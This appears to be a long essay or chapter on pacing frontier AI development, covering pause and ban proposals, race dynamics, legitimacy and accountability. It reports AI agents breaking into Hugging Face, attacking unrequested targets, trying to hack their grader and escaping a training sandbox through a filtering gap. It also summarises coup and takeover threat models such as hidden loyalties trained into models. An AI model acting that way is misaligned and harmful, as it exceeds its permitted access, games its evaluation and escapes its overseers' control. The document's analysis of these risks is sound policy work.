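In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense (Amodei, 2026). Researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time, so they wouldn't have known what to do with the extra time. This is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but a weaker one to a pause for building institutions, because that work could have started without a dangerous model.

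The institute's statement of October 2025 replaced the fixed period with conditions. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement was a few lines long and gave no way to measure either condition.

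Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, made the case for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models rather than designing them, so they cannot choose a model's goals precisely.
2. A superintelligence would therefore probably have goals that nobody intended, and keeping people alive would not serve most of them.
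3. People could not defeat or correct a system far more capable than themselves.
4. Developers would have to succeed at the first attempt, using methods that they had tested only on weaker systems.

If all four premises hold, it makes no difference which country builds a superintelligence first, because everyone loses. Most of the dispute is over the second and fourth premises. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low for superintelligence.

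Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Under this limit, companies could no longer train models as large as many already on sale. The treaty would also move large collections of AI chips into monitored facilities. It would restrict research into more efficient training methods, because these would let developers do more with less computation.

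Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban in September 2026. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), they want to outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Criminal penalties would give companies a much stronger reason to comply than an open letter does, but an American law would do little to stop foreign developers.

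### The events of summer 2026

AI companies' calls for restraint in September had more immediate causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the break-in and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. For two weeks, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

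Employees of frontier companies had also signed an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* adds that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, echoed the claim. Anthropic had just reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for research that could help them build biological weapons.

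Amodei published his essay on September 12 and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form AI would build its successors without human help. The other was the break-in, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

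The evidence for these two reasons differs. The break-in showed that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer did not intend, but it is little evidence of how quickly agents' abilities will grow. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own judgment.

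Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed a slowdown within a day. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's whole reply: "Dario is right."

OpenAI stopped again eight days later. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company ended that training run and then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system for other gaps.

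The suspension ended on October 1. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. By November the company also had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

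The August pause had a set length, whereas the September one was conditional. The latter shows that a company can stop quickly and use the time to fix a specific fault, though OpenAI itself decided when the fix was good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make stopping the default, but its value would depend on who reads the documents and can reject them.

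### Three steps and fourteen days

Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
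3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic adopted the first step immediately. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

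In the November essay, Amodei says he now wants legislation that covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. For the speed limit, he recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, though Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

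Supporters of a full stop think this is far too little. Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that the dangerous level is six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days would then delay reaching it by at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days by at most 12 to 18 months, because staff can keep working with older models during each wait. In September, Amodei hoped that a slowdown would give safety research "an extra year or two". Only the waits of 60 to 90 days come close to that, and Anthropic has not adopted them.

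### If a rival does not wait

President Trump dismissed the September warnings by saying "Whoever wins AI wins." The underlying objection is that a careful developer who waits will lose the lead to a careless one. The hypothetical release from earlier sections can show when this is a good reason not to wait. In that example, releasing the model immediately leaves society $10 billion worse off in expectation, while studying it for a year first leaves society $8 billion better off.

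Now suppose that a rival may release a version twice as dangerous during that year, with probability *q*, and that releasing first would prevent this. The rival's version brings the same $10 billion in benefits but has a 2% chance of a $2 trillion accident, so its expected result is −$30 billion. Society has also spent $1 billion on a study that came too late. In billions of dollars, waiting is therefore worth

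8(1 − *q*) − 31*q* = 8 − 39*q*.

The expected result of waiting is better than −10 as long as *q* is below about 46%. Between about 21% and 46%, it is negative, but waiting is still the less bad choice. The 46% limit depends heavily on the assumptions.

| The rival's version | Value of waiting ($ billion) | Waiting beats releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| Equally dangerous | 8 − 19*q* | If *q* is below 95% |
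| Twice as dangerous | 8 − 39*q* | If *q* is below 46% |
| Four times as dangerous | 8 − 79*q* | If *q* is below 23% |
| Twice as dangerous, and going first would not prevent its release | 8 − 39*q* | Always |

If the rival will release its model anyway, releasing first only adds a second danger, so the rival gives the company no reason to hurry. The objection therefore depends heavily on the assumption that releasing first stops the rival from releasing its own model. This is plausible when two companies compete for the same customers. It is less plausible between countries, because a government that wants its own model for military use will not give up when an American company releases one. An early release may even help the rival by showing what is possible.

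The number of rivals matters too. If six of them each had an independent 10% chance of releasing the dangerous version, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47%, just over the limit. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that many organisations will build models without safeguards whatever anyone else does. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites researchers who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be much more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen uses this example to argue for better defences. It is not a reason to race, since releasing a careful model first would not stop anyone from stripping the safeguards from another.

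Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations sees fatalism in the industry, where many people assume that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. Nielsen also disputes this assumption. He argues that most possible technologies will never exist, so the institutions that steer research make a difference.

The calculation covers accidents but not the balance of power between states. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The debate teacher Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, before its lead became military domination. Without answers, nobody can tell whether a three-month delay gives up anything important.

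Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and he would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If those restrictions work, they would allow more time for caution. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that there is no advantage in being ahead in building something nobody can control.

### Asking worried companies to slow themselves down

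David Sacks, the former White House adviser, replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that if they think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to slow their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument and rejected an emergency moratorium, though he wanted a summit with the companies.

They are partly right, since OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic postponed its next model, all without a new law. Whether self-restraint is enough depends on what it costs the company that tries it. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. A company that races alone takes $3 billion in profit from the other, and each company that races causes $2 billion in expected damage to both. The table shows one company's result.

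| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | $0 | −$5 billion |
| It races | +$1 billion | −$4 billion |

Racing leaves a company $1 billion better off whatever the other does, so both race and each loses $4 billion. Both would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone. This is a collective-action problem, and a rule that binds both companies can solve it.

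The problem disappears if the damage is $4 billion instead of $2 billion. Each company then does better by slowing down even when the other races, so Sacks's advice is sound. Securing a company's own servers against its agents may be a case like this. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which job applicants prefer companies with good safety practices. If he is right, companies lose less by showing restraint, and a company with a large lead can show even more.

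Anthropic accepted 14 days, but Amodei, its chief executive, recommends 60 to 90. The gap could be a rough measure of how much competition constrains the company, or it could mean that Anthropic values its lead more than Amodei's essays suggest.

Self-restraint can fail even without a competitor, because the company in the hypothetical release profits while outsiders bear the risk. Sacks's reply addresses companies that want to be more careful, but it does not address the risk to outsiders when companies are content with it.

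American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need one before acting on safety. Some measures do seem to need no exemption, because each company can invite evaluators on its own. But an agreement to limit the speed of development looks more like a cartel's agreement to limit production. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself.

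### The charge of self-interest

Some of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley regard the warnings as a ploy by the leading companies to lock in favourable rules. A slowdown tends to preserve the existing ranking, and Anthropic was near the top. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went ahead with it in November, while OpenAI postponed its own.

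Other evidence counts against a purely commercial motive. Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly displace stricter state rules, and says that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking rules that suit it would normally take the opposite position on both. The 14-day wait also binds only Anthropic. Even if the motive were entirely commercial, the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face.

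A company's self-interest is a better reason to doubt its promises than to doubt its evidence. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because serious government penalties back up the supervisors. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

### Checking that others comply

An agreement to slow down is worth more if each side can see whether the other keeps it. Suppose inspections cut the chance of a rival's dangerous release from 60% to 30%. In the invented example, waiting is worth −$15.4 billion without inspections, which is worse than releasing at once, and −$3.7 billion with them, which is better.

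Proposals for inspection usually start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's numerical settings during training, and that the developer keep a record of the run. Inspectors would check that the record explained the saved copies, and would track chip sales to find any chips that a developer had not declared.

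Such a system could detect a large secret training run. It would become less useful as better methods reduced the computation needed for a dangerous model, so MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

A speed limit on self-improvement is harder to check. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one. Evaluators inside the company could read its internal logs, so the first of Amodei's steps is important to the other two. China would have to accept similar access, and so far the two governments have gone only as far as a hotline for reporting incidents.

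### The cost of delayed benefits

When Amodei explains why he does not want to stop developing AI, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom develops the point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of something if medicine does not improve.

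In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they might live about 1,400 years, roughly the life expectancy of someone who always kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. On these numbers, building it increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it applies to a permanent ban, not a short delay. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and building it now carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive as long as it cut the risk to about 9.3% or less. It could plausibly do so, but only if the year were used for productive safety research.

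In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until developers have a very capable system, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn more from each month of delay at that stage because they could study the actual system. The strategy assumes that people can safely contain such a system in the meantime, but OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July 2026 and again in September.

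He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. One objection listed in AI Impacts' older *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that fast progress may be safer because it is smoother. If companies keep buying chips and refining their methods during a pause, their models may improve suddenly when it ends. This objection is stronger against a fixed pause on training than against pacing, which lets models improve in smaller steps.

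Counting future people changes the balance again. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for someone who values all possible future lives equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two results are compatible because they concern different groups of people. A dying patient has good reason to want superintelligence soon, while people not yet born would lose little by waiting for a safer version.

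## Who has the right to decide

A dying patient and a person not yet born would probably want superintelligence to arrive at different times. Somebody will in effect choose for both of them, even if only by continuing to build it. A good outcome would not settle whether the person who chose had the right to do so, which is a question of legitimacy.

### A good decision by the wrong party

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials hoped that smartphones could record who had been near an infected person. A central database of contacts would have helped them most, but with some loss of privacy. Contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth system from Apple and Google to work properly, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support human contact tracers. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) leaves open whether the companies struck the right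 balance between privacy and health, but objects that the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that choice.

Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, asks what power is for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Good results answer only the first question. Suppose one person governs three others wisely but could change course at any time. The three still risk mistreatment, are not his equals, and do not govern themselves. Lazar allows an exception for grave emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent a disaster. He expects such cases to be rare, and thinks nobody may override people's objections when those objections could be met without unreasonable sacrifice.

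He calls the right to decide "authority" and uses "legitimacy" only for proper procedure, though most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right itself. He illustrates the difference with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has its position only because Facebook created it.

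### Four standards of legitimacy

Libertarians hold that legitimacy comes from consent and property. People may do what they like with what they own, as long as they do not violate anyone else's rights, and they may bind others only with their agreement.

By the liberal standard, power must be justified to everyone it affects. John Rawls held that a state may coerce its citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they could not reasonably reject. Similarly, anyone who sets the pace of AI would need reasons that the people who bear the risk could accept, including those who will never profit from AI.

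The republican standard in political philosophy is freedom from arbitrary power. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if they never do, as in the usual example of a slave with a kind master.

Under the democratic standard, everyone subject to a decision should have an equal say in it, directly or through representatives. Lazar similarly thinks that the community subject to a power must authorise it.

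| Standard | A chief executive sets the pace | A president sets it by order | An expert agency sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and property | May slow their own company, but may not endanger strangers or restrain rivals | May stop a company from violating people's rights, but may not restrain a harmless one | Has the same limits as the president |
| Justification to all affected | Fails if the main reason is profit | Passes if the order has a lawful basis and public reasons | Passes if it gives reasons that people at risk could accept |
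| Freedom from arbitrary power | Fails, because the executive can reverse the policy at will | Fails unless courts or legislators can check the order | Passes if a statute limits it and courts can review its decisions |
| Equal say | Fails | Passes in part, because voters chose the president but not the policy | Passes only if elected legislators gave it the task and can take it back |

The US government's export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how the standards can conflict. An elected administration issued the order, which counts in its favour on the democratic standard, but critics complained that officials had not explained it, which is a failing on the liberal standard.

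No standard in the table lets an agency decide merely because it knows the most. The philosopher Joseph Raz came closer to that view, arguing that people have reason to obey an authority if doing so helps them act on their own reasons more reliably than judging for themselves would. This supports letting specialists determine whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because nearly everyone wants the same thing from the answer, but it is a poor argument for letting them decide how much risk to accept in return for faster cures, on which well-informed people disagree. A legislature could therefore set the acceptable risk and let the agency measure the actual risk.

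The republican standard may be too demanding. Lazar thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to remove every chance that one person will dominate another, and he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. The libertarian standard is stricter on AI companies than the companies' defenders usually notice, because a customer who accepts the terms of service does not consent for the neighbours. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, makes this lack of consent the main charge against the companies.

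Purely national decisions are problematic under all four standards. An accident with a frontier model could harm people anywhere in the world, but a vote of the whole American public would give a say to about 4% of the world's population.

### Governing through the model

Theories of legitimacy were developed mainly for states, which issue commands and punish people who disobey. AI companies can also govern by deciding in advance what their models will refuse to do. Lazar illustrates this with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary virtual world whose software makes theft and assault impossible. Its residents never have to choose whether to obey the law, but they could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which actions are possible.

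A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is therefore exercising power over its users, even if every refusal is sensible. Part of that power passes to the model. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude on a "constitution" that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Its principles overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked, so the model did much of the interpreting. A user can usually try another company's model, which makes this power less troubling than Pre-Emptopolis. This power would be harder to escape if most people used computers through one model.

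### Sharing power and losing it

The political philosopher Danielle Allen calls her own position power-sharing liberalism. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, build on it with four propositions:

1. Technology ought to advance human flourishing.
2. Flourishing requires autonomy, which includes a share in governing as well as protection from interference.
3. Autonomy therefore requires democratic government.
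4. Autonomy also requires an economy that gives people the material means to use their rights.

Allen and colleagues criticize existing rules for concentrating on privacy, discrimination and other protections for individuals. A country could enforce all of these protections and still leave a few executives to decide what to build next. They want a public body to set the conditions for deployment and to license laboratories that expect to produce new capabilities. They also suggest that AI companies experiment with putting members of the public on their boards.

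Moving decisions to an agency helps only if the public can steer it, so they also recommend ranked-choice voting, nonpartisan primaries and more civic education. These reforms might improve democracy in general, but they would probably take longer than developing several generations of AI models. A Rawlsian liberal could also object that people disagree about what flourishing is, and that a government that promotes it may impose one group's view on everyone else. The emphasis on autonomy partly answers this objection, since it leaves people to choose their own course.

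The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes what he considers an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which democratic institutions fail even though nobody abolishes them. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and security concerns draw them into partnership with the state. Such a company could disrupt a country by withholding its systems, much as a national strike does.

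His second mechanism is the loss of ordinary people's bargaining power. Elites have always needed other people to work and fight for them. If AI and robots can do both, the people who control them have less reason to pay for public education and no reason to support a basic income for workers who lose their jobs. An equal vote might then be worth little, because voters could no longer withhold anything the government needed.

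Many governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and allow them little influence, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast some loss of citizens' bargaining power, though it is only partial evidence because Norway still needs its workers. Carvalho treats competition policy as a critical tool. It should work better against concentration among companies, which depends on the leaders keeping their lead, than against the loss of bargaining power, because ten competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one.

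*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It traces economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power among them. Distinguishing these kinds of power helps show what a law leaves out. For example, an antitrust case may reduce a company's economic power without changing how much its model shapes what users believe.

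They count AI systems as actors because of what the systems do, without claiming that the systems are conscious or are persons. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support because nobody had chosen the agents' targets, although OpenAI had decided to run the test. Checks and balances work when each branch of government has its own interests and can resist the others, but a company can retrain a model that resists it. Counting the model as a separate actor could therefore make power look more divided than it is and let the company blame the model.

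### A government project or decentralised defence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the state should take charge of building superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to do so. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, though he expected something closer to the Pentagon's partnerships with defence contractors than to outright nationalisation. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no private chief executive should command such a weapon. A government project, he argued, would at least have a chain of command, with Congress and the courts to restrain it.

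Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears putting any single group in charge of advanced AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include clean indoor air, faster vaccines and secure software. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see a named group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. The majority chose the delay every time. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the results suggest that a monopoly worries some people more than a long wait.

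Research on coups gives a reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's plan. Someone who seizes power usually needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace people with systems that obey only him. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later uses. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress and the courts, but they too need people to carry out their orders. If AI systems do most of a project's work, they would have to refuse illegal commands, and outsiders would have to check that the systems do.

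Aschenbrenner could reply that company executives can use the same methods with less supervision. That is a good argument against leaving a single company in control, but it does not support having only one project, since a rival with comparable systems could help detect or resist a takeover.

Buterin's plan has the opposite weakness. Nielsen's pandemic virus example showed that removing an open model's safeguards can be cheap. Anyone can copy a model within hours, while improving the air in every school and office may take decades.

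It can be reasonable to fear both concentrated control of advanced AI and wide access to it. Suppose that one project controls a powerful model, and there is a 5% chance that its leader will use it to seize power. If three independent organisations shared control, and a takeover required all three leaders to take part, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. Now suppose that 1,000 people can use the model to start a pandemic, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying. The chance that at least one will try is about 63%. To bring the risk of a pandemic down to 5%, defences would have to stop about 95% of attempts.

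Dividing power protects against a coup because a coup needs cooperation, but one person may be enough to start a pandemic. This favours several supervised developers over a single project or unrestricted release. But the three organisations must be independent, and they would not be if one president could command them all.

Buterin later accepted some central control as a last resort. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that large AI chips should run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. The bodies could stop all the chips together but not single out an enemy's, which would make the power hard to abuse.

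### Whether Amodei should set the pace

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere about pacing AI but is the wrong person to lead the effort. He argues that companies pursue profit, so Amodei will revise his proposals when they hinder Anthropic. Karpf concludes that nobody should let the AI industry design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions.

Karpf expects the embedded evaluators to have the same problem. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible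 for harm.

The best reply is that Amodei needs nobody's permission to slow down his own company. Anthropic's 14-day wait puts strangers in no new danger and does not bind its rivals. He has asked for legislation to limit other companies, and anyone may propose a law, including someone who would profit from it. If he refused to slow down until a legitimate body took over, he would still be setting a pace, and it would be faster than the one he has chosen.

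This reply applies to waiting but not to building. When Anthropic trains a more capable model, it exposes people to a risk they had no part in accepting. Karpf's argument is therefore stronger against Anthropic's decision to keep building than against its restraint. Lazar's exception for emergencies doesn't help Anthropic much, because it could excuse a company that acted alone to prevent a disaster but hardly one whose own work created the danger.

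Amodei's main defence is that politics is too slow. In his June essay, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September he told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which would take years to arrange. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, companies will have made the most important decisions before any such oversight exists.

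Lovely thinks a democratic process would have to begin by asking whether to build advanced AI at all. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles for its model, but it did not ask them that question and was free to ignore their answers. Lovely is also confident that no public would vote to build machines that replace its own labour. This is less certain, since the same voters might want the medicines such machines could discover.

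The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang would put the question to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race to a stag hunt, in which each hunter prefers to cooperate but settles for a hare if he expects the others to leave. Each company in the earlier example gained by racing whatever the other did, but in a stag hunt a company that trusts its rivals to slow down does better by slowing down too, so the players need reassurance more than punishment. Evaluators whom the companies engage cannot reassure a rival government, though an independent assembly might. But reassurance would not sway a government that prefers to win the race, as President Trump says his does, and an assembly could not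 compel it to slow down.

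## What makes an official accountable

An official can have the right to make decisions about AI without having to answer for bad ones. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens argues that "accountability" has become a loose term for all sorts of good intentions, and he defines it more narrowly. In his definition, an actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

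Officials are accountable only if they have to explain themselves. The consequences need only be possible, and they can come from someone other than the body that hears the explanation. An audit office usually cannot force an agency to stop wasting money, but it can report the waste to a parliament that can.

### Responsibility, transparency and liability

Responsibility concerns who caused something or had a duty to prevent it, while accountability concerns who has to answer for it. Someone can be to blame for a disaster without ever having to explain it, and a minister may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met.

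Transparency means making information available. Bovens considers it necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since no particular body has to examine what an agency publishes. A developer that posts its safety plan online is accountable for the plan only if somebody can question the developer and act on the answers.

Liability requires payment but not necessarily an explanation. A lawsuit can make a company explain itself in court, but the company may settle first, or its insurer may pay. Under strict liability, the company owes damages even if it has a good explanation.

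Bovens also separates accountability from consultation, which happens before a decision. Anthropic's survey on its model's principles, for example, gave the public some influence but no power to judge what the company did next.

### What the official needs

Bovens defines a relationship and says little about the official's working conditions, but his elements imply several. An official needs:

- authority, because nobody can justify a choice that was not theirs to make;
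- information, because the explanation has to rest on what the official knew at the time;
- time to use that information before deciding;
- expertise, either their own or that of staff they can rely on;
- someone able to remove them or correct their decision.

An official who lacks authority, information, time or expertise can explain little about a decision beyond the fact that she approved it. If nobody can correct or remove her, even a terrible explanation has no consequences. The forum that hears her explanation also needs some expertise to judge whether it is sound, however fluent it may be.

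An official's accountability depends partly on who can remove them and on what grounds. A president who can dismiss a regulator for any reason can punish bad work, but can also punish a sound decision that hurt an ally. Limiting the grounds for dismissal reduces this danger, but makes it harder to remove someone who is merely mediocre.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands". With a frontier model, the contributors also include the engineers who trained it, the evaluators who tested it, the executives who set the release date and the customers who connected it to their own systems. Some of these people will have left their jobs before any harm appears.

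Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to deal with this.

| Who answers | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The forum need not work out who did what | Shareholders or taxpayers may bear the cost while the people involved keep their jobs |
| The person at the top | Everyone knows in advance who will have to answer | That person may have known nothing about the mistake |
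| Any member | The forum can always find someone | It treats a junior statistician like the director who ordered a fraud |
| Each person, according to their contribution | It is the fairest | It requires detailed evidence of each contribution |

California sought to hold the company responsible when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Thompson preferred to judge individuals. He held officials responsible to the extent that they helped cause the outcome and cannot plead ignorance or compulsion. That works only if the organisation records who approved each step and who objected, so a rule requiring such records may improve accountability more than a larger fine would.

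### The responsibility gap

Even with perfect records, there might be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker and the operator of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, so some of the harm it causes will be nobody's fault. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

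The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that such a gap would result from human choices, not from the technology's complexity. People can decide in advance who must test a system, watch it and switch it off. OpenAI may not have foreseen that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but a developer can foresee that agents might leave a test environment and can make a named person responsible for containing them. If California is right that OpenAI had repeatedly lost control of agents during testing, the general danger was foreseeable.

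Assigning duties in advance closes the gap in accountability, because somebody always has to explain what happened. But there may be nobody to blame, because a person can carry out every duty well and the model can still cause harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Strict liability could compensate the victims in such cases. Matthias's problem then remains only for people who think victims are also owed someone to blame. It is not obvious that victims are owed this, since nobody is to blame for many ordinary accidents.

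### The moral crumple zone

A person can easily be given a duty they cannot carry out. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who protects an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

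John Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* also applies the term to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's software never classified the victim as a pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected a real duty and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a machine that usually worked, which people do badly.

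### Clearing a model that later causes harm

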